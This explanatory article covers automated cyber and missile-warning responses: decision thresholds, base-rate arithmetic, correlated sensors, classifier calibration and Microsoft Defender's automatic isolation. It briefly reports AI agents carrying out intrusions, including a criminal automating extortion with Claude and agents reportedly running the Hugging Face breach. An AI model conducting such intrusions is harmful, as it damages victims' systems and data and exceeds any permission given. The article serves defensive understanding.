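# Automated defensive response: letting machines act on a warning without waiting for a human decision

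## The time between a warning and a response

Automated defensive response means letting a machine act on a warning of attack without waiting for a person to decide. Much of it is routine. Security software disconnects a laptop from an office network when the laptop behaves as though an intruder controls it. Stock exchange computers stop trading when prices move by a set amount. In a market panic the threat is a rush of selling rather than an attack, but the problem of time is much the same. Other systems are rarer and far more dangerous. Some missile defences can fire without a human order, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make nuclear retaliation possible even if an attack had killed its leaders.

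Automated defensive responses exist because decisions take time and an attacker can use that time. The *warning-to-action gap* is the time between the first sign of an attack and when a defensive response takes effect. It has four steps. *Detecting* means noticing the sign. *Confirming* means establishing that the sign points to a real attack and not to a fault or an innocent mistake. *Deciding* means choosing a response and getting permission for it, which in a large organisation may involve waking someone up. *Acting* means carrying out the response. In practice the steps overlap, and a defender may go through them several times during one attack.

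### One intrusion, from the first alert to the last repair

In April 2025 criminals broke into the network of the Co-op Group, a British retailer. Rob Elsey, who runs its technology, and Dominic Kendal-Ward, its general counsel, described the attack to Parliament that July. The Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) is the company's own account and may make the response look better than it was, but it describes the sequence of events in unusual detail.

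On Friday 25 April someone impersonated a Co-op employee, answered the security questions correctly and got the employee's account reset. About an hour later the intruders began to misuse the account. Elsey mentioned no alarm during that hour, and it is hard to see what would have raised one, since a reset by someone who knows the answers looks like any other. Once the misuse began, detection took minutes. Monitoring software restricted what the account could do and alerted Elsey's staff, who logged in. The software acted before staff confirmed the intrusion, and Elsey granted that the activity would at first have looked like a colleague's.

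His staff did the rest manually, locking accounts for the next 12 to 24 hours in what he called a firefight. On the Sunday they restricted remote access to the company's systems, which kept the criminals out but stopped some employees from working at home.

A second warning came the following Thursday. Software inside the network was trying to contact a website that the attackers controlled, a usual step before they download ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. The defences blocked the addresses they recognised. But that part of the network was making some 4,000 website contacts a minute, and Elsey could not be sure that every hostile address was on the list, so his team paused all communication in that zone. This is called *isolation*, which means cutting a device, account or network segment off from the rest so that an intruder cannot spread.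 The pause lasted about a week while the team rebuilt roughly 40 key systems, and service returned after about 14 days. The ransomware never ran, but the attackers had already copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth.

The isolation left shops and online sales running, but it forced depots to use manual processes, funeral staff to work on paper and the legal-services business to stop taking new clients. A committee member compared the response to a doctor cutting off a limb to save the body, and Kendal-Ward thought it was a good analogy.

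The machine took the small action at once, and people took the large one six days later. The testimony does not settle whether a machine should have isolated the zone on the Friday. The evidence at that point concerned one misbehaving account, and a wrong guess would have meant days of paper orders for nothing. But the intruders' software had reached a number of the network's main controllers by the Thursday, and an earlier pause might have avoided some of the rebuilding.

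Marks & Spencer, another British retailer, was attacked in April and fared worse than the Co-op, with its operations disrupted for weeks. Its chairman told the same committee that hackers entered on 17 April and that the company detected them two days later, according to The Star's *M&S says April cyberattack caused by third-party impersonation* (2025). The comparison is imperfect because the networks differed and the Co-op had divided its own into separate segments. Still, faster decisions would not have helped M&S during those two days, because it did not yet know about the intrusion.

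### What a minute is worth to the attacker

Minutes matter because the first machine an intruder compromises, such as an ordinary employee's laptop, is seldom the one the intruder wants. The intruder uses it to look for passwords and move to other machines. *Breakout time* is the time between compromising the first machine and moving to another. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that breakout time in criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. It said this was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. CrowdStrike also described an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of entry.

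These figures come from a vendor and cover only the intrusions it happened to see. The vendor also sells automated protection, so short breakout times are good for its business. The argument doesn't depend on the exact breakout time, though. Once breakout happens, the defender has to find and cut off an unknown number of machines instead of one.

Suppose an alert arrives immediately, an analyst takes ten minutes to confirm it, a manager takes fifteen to approve a response, and the disconnection takes five. The total is thirty minutes, one more than CrowdStrike's average. Without the manager's approval, the response takes fifteen minutes, well ahead of the average intruder. Against the 27-second intruder, removing that approval is not enough, and the analyst's confirmation has to be removed too.

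Besides being fast, an attacker can plan and make decisions before the attack begins, while the defender has to decide how to respond during it. The attacker also chooses the timing, and a sensible one picks a night, a weekend or a holiday, when the people with authority are hardest to reach. The attacker can keep carrying out the plan until the defender decides what to do.

Defenders may also have less time to respond after a minor alert than they used to. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which does the damage. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, put the median time before that hand-off at more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). However, such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing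 off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

### The delay that automation can remove

Automation removes the decision step more completely than any other. If someone has written the rule in advance ("when an account does this, lock it"), nobody has to approve the action when the warning arrives.

Automation speeds up only part of the work of confirming an attack. Software can compare signals from many machines much faster than an analyst can read them. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026, an AI-assisted system that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion. Analysis that would usually take days took hours, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But the evidence is often ambiguous, and reading it faster doesn't change that. CrowdStrike found no malware in 82% of its 2025 detections, because intruders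 increasingly use valid passwords and approved software, which makes them look like staff. There is also more to check. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that suspicious activity triggered by AI agents was growing at 2.5 times the rate of activity triggered by people.

Automated response does little about late detection. Mandiant's median intrusion in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and only 52% of the victims found the first evidence themselves. If a person then takes an hour to decide on a response, automating that decision shortens the total time by about 0.3%. Mandiant's cases probably lean towards serious intrusions, since a company that stops an intruder in the first ten minutes has less reason to call in investigators. For espionage the median was 122 days, and spies in particular favour routers and similar devices that ordinary monitoring software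 does not cover. *Assume autonomy*, a 2026 opinion piece in Computer Weekly, argues that an organisation without a clear view of its own network cannot safely automate decisions about it, and calls the result of trying "automated guesswork".

Automation also helps little against a kind of attack that nobody foresaw. Rules cover only what their writers imagined, and systems that learn from data have only past data to learn from. Kutscher estimated that, on average, attackers first used a software flaw seven days before its patch was released. Software that watches for unusual behaviour as well as known attacks can catch some of these cases, but it will also flag a lot of harmless activity.

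### Who decides, and what a mistake costs

Every automated system needs a *trigger*, the condition that makes it act. The warning behind the trigger can fail in two ways. A *false alarm* is a warning when there is no attack, as when an employee logs in from a hotel abroad and the software treats the login as a thief's. A *missed attack* sets off no warning, or none in time, as when intruders spent two days inside M&S. Making a trigger more sensitive usually reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, and where real attacks are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber true ones.

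A person can have one of three roles in an automated response. A human is *in the loop* if they must approve each action, as when Elsey's team at the Co-op chose to pause a whole network zone. A human is *on the loop* if they can stop an action that the machine has begun. The Co-op's software restricted the first account by itself, but staff could have lifted the restriction if the employee had turned out to be genuine. A human is *out of the loop* if they can neither approve an action nor stop it, as with a filter that drops a connection to a blacklisted address in milliseconds.

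*Pre-delegation* is authority to respond, given in advance to a subordinate or a machine for stated conditions. A hospital that allows its night technician to unplug any infected server without calling the director has pre-delegated, and so has a hospital that gives software the same authority. In both cases the defender decides before the attack begins, as the attacker does, so defenders can remove some of the attacker's advantage without automation. The Co-op's board had rehearsed almost exactly this scenario, and Kendal-Ward said the most useful part of the preparation was setting out how to make decisions under pressure. Rehearsal can cut response time from hours to minutes, but not to seconds.

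A *reversible response* is one that the defender can undo with little trouble or harm if the warning proves false. Locking an employee's account is reversible because a phone call can unlock it. The Co-op's isolation of a zone doesn't meet this definition, because a mistaken isolation would have been very damaging even though the connections were later restored. If an interceptor missile hits an airliner, that cannot be undone at all.

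A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, gives the main reason to doubt that keeping a person in the loop everywhere is safe. It argues that AI can shrink the time for observing and making sense of a situation almost to nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed if a person has to make the decision. And if that person cannot check the machine's work in the time available, review becomes rubber-stamping, which keeps the delay but loses the safeguard. That seems right for reviewers who have thousands of alerts to clear and only seconds for each. The argument is weaker where a reviewer needs only to spot something absurd, a kind of check that the essay itself allows catches real errors. The essay recommends treating reversible actions differently from irreversible ones, and contained effects differently from spreading ones.

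### Attackers at computer speed

Defenders have automated some responses for decades, but the argument that this has become urgent is recent. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, argued that AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) now hack "at computer speeds and scale". Most of their evidence came from that summer. Seven teams in a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, had found 54 new vulnerabilities in a target system in four hours of computing. The AI company Anthropic had reported that a criminal used its model Claude to automate a whole extortion campaign, from scouting networks to working out how much ransom to demand.

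The three write that an agent can be useful without being better than the best human hackers. It needs to excel at only one of four things (speed, scale, scope or sophistication), and they expect agents eventually to excel at all four. Agents also let average criminals do what only experts could do before. In their view, attackers already had the advantage, and defenders are now losing time they took for granted, such as the weeks between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

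The paper describes its forecasts as speculation, and in Kutscher's report Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, tracing the vast majority to ordinary human and systemic failures. The Hugging Face intrusion came after both publications. AI agents ran it from beginning to end, taking more than 17,000 recorded actions and moving through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's own models (Fortune, 2026). Afterwards Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that some signals had previously taken longer. The intrusion shows that such attacks can happen, but one case doesn't show how common they will be.

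Even if Adkins and colleagues are right about the attackers, machines should not necessarily answer every warning alone. Most of the defensive uses of AI they sketch would find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, leaving fewer attacks to respond to. They also note that patching software automatically, without the vendor's approval, raises questions about whether the patch is correct and who is liable if it isn't. Responding automatically to a warning raises the same questions, with less time to check the response.

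Removing the human decision may take away the attacker's timing advantage, but it may also create other dangers. A machine that acts within a second does so on false warnings as well as true ones. An enemy who learns what triggers the machine may be able to trigger it on purpose, and two such machines facing each other could escalate a conflict that nobody chose. How much these dangers matter depends heavily on whether anyone can repair the mistake. A wrongly isolated computer can go back on the network, and a halted market can reopen, though some traders will have lost money. A missile defence that fires at the wrong aircraft kills people. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because a missile's flight time leaves leaders only minutes to judge a warning and a mistaken launch could not be undone.

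## How a machine decides that a warning is real

Few warnings are certain, so whoever writes a trigger has to choose how probable an attack must be before the machine acts. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistaken response would do and how much a delay would do. These harms differ greatly between a laptop and a missile, but the same formula applies to both.

### When acting beats waiting

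Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let C be the harm of acting on a false alarm, and let L be the harm that acting now prevents, compared with waiting, if the attack is real. A machine that acts does harm C whenever the alarm is false, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × C. A machine that waits allows extra harm L whenever the alarm is true, so its expected harm is p × L. Acting is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

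p > C / (C + L)

Suppose security software suspects that an intruder controls an office laptop. If the software cuts the laptop off by mistake, its owner loses an hour of work, so C is 1. If it leaves a real intruder connected while an analyst investigates, repairs take 200 hours, so L is 200. Both numbers are illustrative. The threshold, C/(C + L), is 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the software should cut the laptop off even if 99 out of 100 such alarms are false.

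It can be right to act on a warning that is probably false if waiting could do much more harm than acting wrongly. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, pointed out that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of doctors, who may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy. If a wrongful action does as much harm as a delay, a machine should act when the warning is more than 50% likely to be real, and if it does 99 times as much harm, the threshold rises to 99%.

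L is only the part of an attack's damage that acting now would prevent. If an intruder has already copied the customer database, disconnecting the server doesn't bring the data back, so L may be small even though the attack was a disaster. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) makes a similar point about software that watches AI agents and restarts any that seem likely to fail. In its mathematical example, a monitor that is right 90% of the time can raise the agents' success rate by 35 percentage points or lower it by 5, depending entirely on how likely a fresh attempt is to succeed.

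The formula also treats C and L as known. A company can estimate the cost of an hour without a laptop. But nobody can calculate the harm of shooting down an airliner in the same units as the harm of failing to stop a missile, so in such cases people have to choose the ratio that the machine applies.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

The decision also depends on p, the probability that the warning is real. p depends on both the detector's accuracy and how common attacks are.

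Suppose a site has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being attacked on any day, and its detector raises an alarm on 99.9% of attack days and on one in 10,000 quiet days. Over 10 million days (for example, 10,000 such sites for 1,000 days each), there would be about 100 attacks, and the detector would catch nearly all of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms, so about 100 in 1,100 alarms, or 9%, would be real.

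Bayes' rule gives the same answer in general form. If a is the chance of an attack, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

p = (a × d) / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

p is the detector's *precision*, the share of its alarms that concern real attacks. At 9%, the software should still disconnect the laptop, because the threshold for doing so is 0.5%. A response with a threshold of 50% should not go ahead on this alarm alone.

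Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to computer security. He assumed, without measuring, that a small network produced a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and gave a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would be false. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that staff would stop caring about them. The detection rate made less difference. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduced the share of real alarms only from about 66% to 58%. False alarms are a problem even at low error rates because almost all the records are harmless. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and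 a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the problem remained.

### When the chance of attack changes

If the same invented detector is used in a crisis, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 on any day, about 99% of its alarms are real, even though the detector has not changed.

A machine that uses a fixed estimate of the chance of attack will therefore misjudge alarms when conditions change. Suppose it acts only when an alarm is at least 50% likely to be real. If its designers assumed a 1 in 100,000 chance of attack, it will treat an alarm during a crisis as 9% likely to be real and do nothing, which will probably be a mistake. If they assumed 1 in 100, it will treat a peacetime alarm as 99% likely to be real and act, although ten out of eleven such alarms are false.

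Correcting the assumption is simple in principle. Elkan proved a formula for converting a probability that is right for one base rate (how common the event is) into one that is right for another. The machine takes the odds it first calculated that the warning is real, multiplies them by the new base-rate odds of an attack, and divides by the old base-rate odds. But the formula works only if attacks and harmless events look the same as before and just their frequency has changed. That is doubtful in a crisis, when armies hold exercises and aircraft fly unusual routes. If the crisis also made false alarms ten times as common, about 91% of the invented detector's alarms would be real instead of 99%.

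Someone also has to update the estimate of how likely an attack is. In American missile warning, people made this estimate by judgement, according to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013). NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, gave equal weight to satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence (its assessment of whether an attack was likely). Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis the intelligence was already positive, so NORAD needed only one more positive sign, from either satellites or radar. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors, so in a nuclear crisis it could count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

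Bayesian arithmetic supports requiring less sensor evidence when an attack is more likely, but nobody has a record of past nuclear attacks from which to estimate that likelihood. If analysts believed it was 1 in 100 and it was really 1 in 10,000, an alarm from the invented detector would have about a 50% chance of being real. Judgement can also correct a sensor that overstates the danger. *Man and Machine* (2013) recounts that in 1960 an American radar warning nominally meant a 99.9% likelihood of attack, but the Soviet leader was in New York at the time, which made an attack less plausible.

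### What a second sensor adds

Suppose the site adds another detector with the same error rates and acts only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days (10,000 × 10,000). In peacetime, about 99.9% of the joint alarms would be real, up from 9% for one detector. The site would miss slightly more attacks, about 0.2% instead of 0.1%, because it would not respond if either detector failed to raise an alarm.

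But detectors often share a power supply, a piece of software or a mistaken assumption about what an attack looks like. Suppose that 1% of each detector's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the other. Joint false alarms then happen about once in a million days, a hundred times as often as if the errors were independent, and the share of joint alarms that are real falls to about 91%. Adding a third detector with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would set off all three.

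Safety engineers call these events common cause failures, which the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines as multiple failures from shared root causes. They usually estimate what fraction of failures have a common cause, often by scoring a system's design and operation on a checklist. The 1% used here is an illustrative value for that fraction, and the results depend heavily on it. At 10%, joint false alarms would come about once in 100,000 days, and only about half of the peacetime alarms would be real.

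Missile warning systems use sensors that work on different physical principles to avoid shared errors. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, while radar detects an object in flight. According to RAND, a US research organisation, requiring both to agree lets operators screen out false alarms that come from only one type of sensor, but not all false alarms. Independent sensors also don't protect against faults that occur after they report, such as the failed computer chip that once put random numbers of missiles on American displays, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes. Waiting for a second sensor also takes time. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China's system probably lacks this two-sensor safeguard, and that China probably prefers technical fixes to political or regulatory safeguards that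 could slow its response.

Consulting several AI models instead of one may add less than it seems to. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Network traffic is very different from legal questions, so the 87% figure can't be carried over, but a defender who wants two models to check each other should measure how often they make the same mistake before multiplying their error rates together.

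### Choosing where the alarm goes off

Most detectors produce a score, and the designer chooses the score at which the alarm goes off. A lower cut-off makes the detector more sensitive. Axelsson noted that, at the extreme, a detector that flags every event as an intrusion catches every intrusion but is useless.

The table shows illustrative results for one detector at three settings, over a million laptop-days with 100 attacks. L is 200 throughout. The last two columns give the total harm from false alarms and missed attacks, first for a response that does little harm (C = 1) and then for one that does much more (C = 100).

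| Setting | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Total harm, C = 1 | Total harm, C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99 | 10,000 | 1% | 10,200 | 1,000,200 |
| Middle | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 3,000 | 102,000 |
| Strict | 60 | 100 | 38% | 8,100 | 18,000 |
| Never acts | 0 | 0 | none | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The middle setting is best for the less disruptive response, and the strict setting is best for the more disruptive one. With the more disruptive response, a detector on the middle setting does five times as much harm as having no detector.

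The sensitive setting is too sensitive even for the less disruptive response. On average, 1% of its alarms are real, which is above the 0.5% threshold, but the threshold applies to each alarm. Moving from the middle setting to the sensitive one catches 9 more attacks and adds 9,000 false alarms, so only about 0.1% of the added alarms are real. For the same reason, a high average, such as the 99% precision Microsoft gives for its automated isolation, doesn't show that the cut-off is in the right place, because the system may be ignoring many weaker alarms worth acting on.

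Filling in such a table requires enough attacks to count. A company with 100,000 laptops, each with the invented detector, would see about one attack and ten false alarms a day, and could adjust the cut-off within weeks. A single site with the same detector would see about one attack every 270 years. Staged attacks can supply some of the missing data, but it takes about 3,000 of them without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one attack in 1,000, and the result holds only if real attackers behave like the staged ones.

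This problem is worst for missile warning. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) warned that real launches are too infrequent to train machine learning systems well, so builders will rely on simulations, which depend on intelligence about other countries' missiles. A system trained mostly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misjudge a new North Korean one. They also argued that a long run of correct "no attack" readings would lead operators to overestimate the system's accuracy, a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Such a record is weak evidence of accuracy, because a detector that never raised an alarm would have the same one until the first attack.

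### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

Many triggers are fixed rules, such as "lock the account after ten wrong passwords". The machine doesn't calculate the probability that the warning is real when the rule fires, because the rule's author decided in advance, perhaps without noticing, that it would be high enough to act on. A fixed rule can be badly chosen, but a person can read it and know exactly what will set it off.

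A learned classifier uses past examples to judge which events look like attacks. It can detect combinations of signs that no rule-writer would think of. Its output often looks like a probability, so it is easy to use in the decision rule, but this works only if the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the events it scores at 90% are attacks. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), most existing classifiers are not calibrated and are often overconfident.

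A fixed cut-off can stop working when conditions change, even if the score still ranks attacks above harmless traffic fairly well. Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a classifier on Monday to Thursday of a standard set of recorded network traffic and tested it on about 703,000 connections from Friday. Given a random attack and a random harmless connection, it scored the attack higher about 85% of the time. But the attacks' scores had drifted downwards, and only 8% of attacks scored above the fixed cut-off. During a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm the network, when attacks made up between 46% and 99% of connections, almost none did.

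The classifier had kept much of its ability to tell attacks from harmless traffic, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. Someone who knew what Friday's attacks looked like could have moved it, but a defender doesn't know that during an attack. Bouke and colleagues also tested classifiers on attack types left out of the training data. Detection fell to zero, but F1, a common summary of accuracy, stayed above 0.998 because harmless traffic far outnumbered the missed attacks. The traffic comes from a benchmark with known labelling faults, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a working network. A high summary score can probably hide missed attacks there too.

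A change only in how common each kind of case is may do less damage. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, studied models that choose among options supplied by the user and give each a probability. Their example is a bank that sends a customer's message to a person whenever the model is less than 90% confident. If complaints jump from one message in ten to four in ten after an outage, answers given with 90% confidence may no longer be right 90% of the time. They simulated moderate changes of this kind on five datasets and found that the changes mattered less than the calibration errors the models already had. Jev, a commercial model whose vendor calls it calibrated, had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 28 percentage points on hate speech before any change. The tests altered only how common each class was,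 and by far less than the thousandfold jump in the crisis example, whereas real attackers also change how their attacks look.

Models like Jev raise another difficulty, because a defender can use them without training them on local data. Their predictions imply a rate of attacks that is not stated anywhere. Iqbal and colleagues estimated this "implicit prior" by averaging the model's predictions over a sample of cases. Using the estimate to correct for changed frequencies cut Jev's calibration error by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points on the two datasets where that error was largest. Recalibrating with labelled examples helped much more, but many defenders lack labelled examples of real attacks.

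### Making it safe to wait

A better detector raises p for real attacks. A defender can also change the threshold by changing C or L. Making a response easier to undo lowers C, which lowers the threshold and strengthens the case for letting a machine act. Making it safer to wait lowers L, which has the opposite effect.

In the laptop example, C = 1 and L = 200. Suppose the company divides its network so that an intruder on one laptop can reach very little in the time an analyst needs, and L falls to 4. Both values of L are illustrative. The threshold rises from 0.5% to 20%. Before the change, an alarm that was 9% likely to be real justified cutting the laptop off. With the same detector and the same alarm, the software should now leave the laptop connected and call the analyst, because the company no longer needs an instant decision.

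Waiting also lets the defender gather evidence, such as a second sensor's reading. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models how intelligence analysts decide when to alert leaders. It treats the timing of a warning as a balance between a false alert and a missed one, given the lead time the response needs. If a response takes twenty minutes and the attack arrives in thirty, the defender has ten minutes to gather evidence. Shortening the response to five minutes gives the defender twenty-five. Automating the execution of a response can therefore give a person more time to decide.

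With nuclear weapons, C is so large that the threshold should be close to certainty unless L is enormous too. L looks enormous because leaders fear losing the ability to retaliate, so weapons that can survive an attack reduce L. Falcone and colleagues backed a related idea called "decide-under-attack", in which a president who receives a warning can order a delayed strike. The strike would go ahead even if the president died or lost contact, but the president could cancel it if the warning proved false. This lowers L because the president could wait for proof without losing the chance to respond. However, the plan depends on the president being able to cancel the strike, and Falcone and colleagues acknowledged that an enemy could defeat it by faking a convincing attack and then cutting communications.

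## Automated isolation of computers and accounts

Isolating a computer is one of the easier responses to automate, because cutting off one employee's laptop does little harm and an administrator can usually reconnect it quickly. Microsoft's security software, Defender, includes a feature called *automatic attack disruption*, which isolates computers and locks accounts without waiting for human approval.

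### How attack disruption works

According to Microsoft, attack disruption has three stages. Defender first gathers signals from computers, user accounts, email and online applications, and groups those that seem to belong to one attack into a single incident. It then identifies the computers and accounts the attacker controls, and finally cuts them off.

The grouping matters because a single signal is usually ambiguous. An employee may have ordinary reasons for opening an unfamiliar attachment, running a command or copying a lot of files. If one account does all three within ten minutes, an attack is much more likely. Acting on single alerts would be unworkable in a large organisation. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of network alerts in which analysts received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or about two to thirteen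 a day, concerned real attacks. To weigh combinations of signals, Defender uses several kinds of machine learning, including small language models and graph models, which represent the links between things such as computers and accounts.

Defender acts only if the evidence passes a confidence test. Microsoft says its detectors maintain a precision of at least 99% for these actions, measured on data from real networks. A new detector first runs in audit mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them. Microsoft then releases it gradually, and staff watch around the clock for odd behaviour.

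If the evidence passes, Defender chooses among several responses. Microsoft uses "isolating" a device to mean that software on the device itself blocks its traffic, and "containing" it to mean that other computers refuse to communicate with it.

| Response | What Defender does | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a device | Blocks nearly all network traffic from the device itself | The link to Defender, and any exceptions the customer has set |
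| Contain a device | Makes other computers that run Defender refuse its traffic | Its connections to computers without Defender |
| Disable an account | Suspends the account in the company's user directory | Other accounts |
| Contain an account | Blocks the account's logins and file access on computers that run Defender | The account itself, on other systems |
| Restrict a critical server | Blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic | The server's essential functions |

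Automatic isolation is the newest of these. Microsoft released it as a preview in May 2026, for employees' workstations only. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), an unsigned technical blog post, explains what it adds. If an intruder takes over a laptop in a coffee shop, containment doesn't help, because no other company computers are nearby to block the laptop's traffic. Isolation works anywhere the laptop has a connection. Containment, however, works on devices that don't run Defender, such as an old printer.

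People are on the loop in this system and can reverse any of these actions. Customers can set Defender's other repairs to "semi-automatic", but Microsoft says attack disruption needs no approval even then. To stop it, customers must exclude particular accounts or devices, or turn off automated responses for a group of devices. Microsoft advises doing so only for a limited number.

Automatic isolation ends after a set period, as iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* describes, and staff can end it sooner. The expiry limits the harm from a false alarm that nobody notices. But if the alarm was real and nobody has cleaned the computer by then, it goes back on the network still infected, so a customer whose analysts don't work weekends needs isolation to last longer than a weekend.

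### 128 seconds at QNET

Microsoft has published a timeline of one automatic isolation at the direct-selling company QNET in 2026. A user opened a malicious file, which started mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program that attackers often abuse. The program contacted the attacker's server and downloaded more code. When that code ran, two of Defender's detection engines raised alerts within the same second.

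| Time | Event | Seconds since the first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | First alerts | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | Defender decides to isolate the device | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | Defender starts the isolation | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | The device is off the network | 128 |

Defender spent 102 of the 128 seconds comparing the alerts and choosing a response, and the other 26 carrying out the isolation. Automation had removed the wait for a human decision, so most of the remaining delay came from confirming the attack.

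The software needed 102 seconds even though two engines had already agreed. The engines belong to the same product and were watching the same laptop, so one unusual but innocent command could have set off both.

The 128 seconds are counted from the alert, but the attack started earlier. Microsoft's timeline puts the opening of the file, the first contact with the attacker's server and the first steps to keep the attacker's code running after a restart between 08:30 and 09:22. If that is right, the code had been active for between three and a half and 55 minutes when Defender cut the laptop off. Microsoft contradicts this elsewhere in the same account, putting the opening of the file at about 09:23:20, which would make the whole attack about two minutes long.

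The start time affects how Defender's response compares with CrowdStrike's breakout times (29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest). If the attack began at 09:23:20, the isolation came nearly 27 minutes before an average intruder would have reached a second machine, but about 100 seconds after the fastest would have. If it began at 08:30, an average intruder would have reached a second machine about 26 minutes before the isolation. The QNET intruder made no attempt to move to another machine, so the case doesn't show whether Defender would have acted in time to prevent it.

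It is also a single favourable case, reported by the seller. Microsoft argues that waiting for a person could have given the attacker time to steal passwords, but it doesn't estimate how long QNET's small security team would have taken. More usefully, QNET's technology chief said that his staff could now concentrate on finding the cause of an intrusion instead of racing to contain it. An analyst who has to stop an attack as well as investigate it will probably investigate it badly.

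In an older case described by Microsoft, attackers used a stolen account to try to encrypt a company's computers over the network about half an hour after their activity began. Defender had already contained the account, so the computers that ran Defender were safe. This did not end the intrusion, and later that day the attackers tried again with other stolen accounts. Defender contained those too, but the company still had to find out how the attackers kept getting in.

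### What a precision of 99% leaves out

If 99% of automatic actions concern real attacks, the other 1% affect legitimate computers or accounts. At that rate, if Defender took 10,000 such actions in a month across all its customers, about 100 would be mistakes.

Accuracy also varies widely between customers, which the average doesn't show. Suppose that in one year Defender isolates 199 compromised laptops and one uncompromised laptop at a company that attackers often target. At a company they rarely target, it isolates one of each. Across both companies, 200 of 202 isolations are correct, or 99%, but half of those at the second company are wrong. trackr.live likewise warns customers not to infer their own error rate from the 99% average, and notes that Microsoft has published no overall false-positive rate.

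Microsoft decides which actions were correct by combining the output of its machine learning models, signals from its products and the judgement of its experts. Some of this evidence is the same kind that triggered the action, so Microsoft may repeat the software's mistake and count a false alarm as a real attack. Customer complaints presumably help correct some of these errors.

Precision leaves out missed attacks. If Defender acts 100 times and is right 99 times, its precision is 99% whether there were 99 attacks or 99,000.

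A single threshold also doesn't account for how much harm different mistakes do. The office laptop in the earlier example was worth cutting off at only a 0.5% probability of intrusion, so a high threshold leaves many probable intrusions waiting for an analyst. For a tablet in an operating theatre, even a 1% chance of wrongly cutting it off may be too high. trackr.live recommends that companies list such machines in advance and have managers outside the security team approve the list, because those managers know how much damage an interruption would do.

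The high bar has a reasonable defence. Microsoft acknowledges that security teams may hesitate to allow automatic actions that could disrupt the business. If the software cut off innocent employees every week, many customers would turn it off and lose its protection against obvious attacks too. The simple calculation for one laptop leaves out this risk.

Attackers can also trigger false alarms deliberately. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), a SANS Institute paper warns that an attacker could, under certain conditions, use the new function to disable all of a company's accounts.

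### What outside testers found

There is little independent evidence about how well attack disruption works. Prinos and Brush ran the most direct test, although they work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the automated attack tool they used. They built a network of eight computers, protected it with Defender and attacked it 20 times over nine days. They mainly wanted to evaluate AI agents that choose Defender's settings, so they had to separate the effect of the agents' choices from what Defender did on its own.

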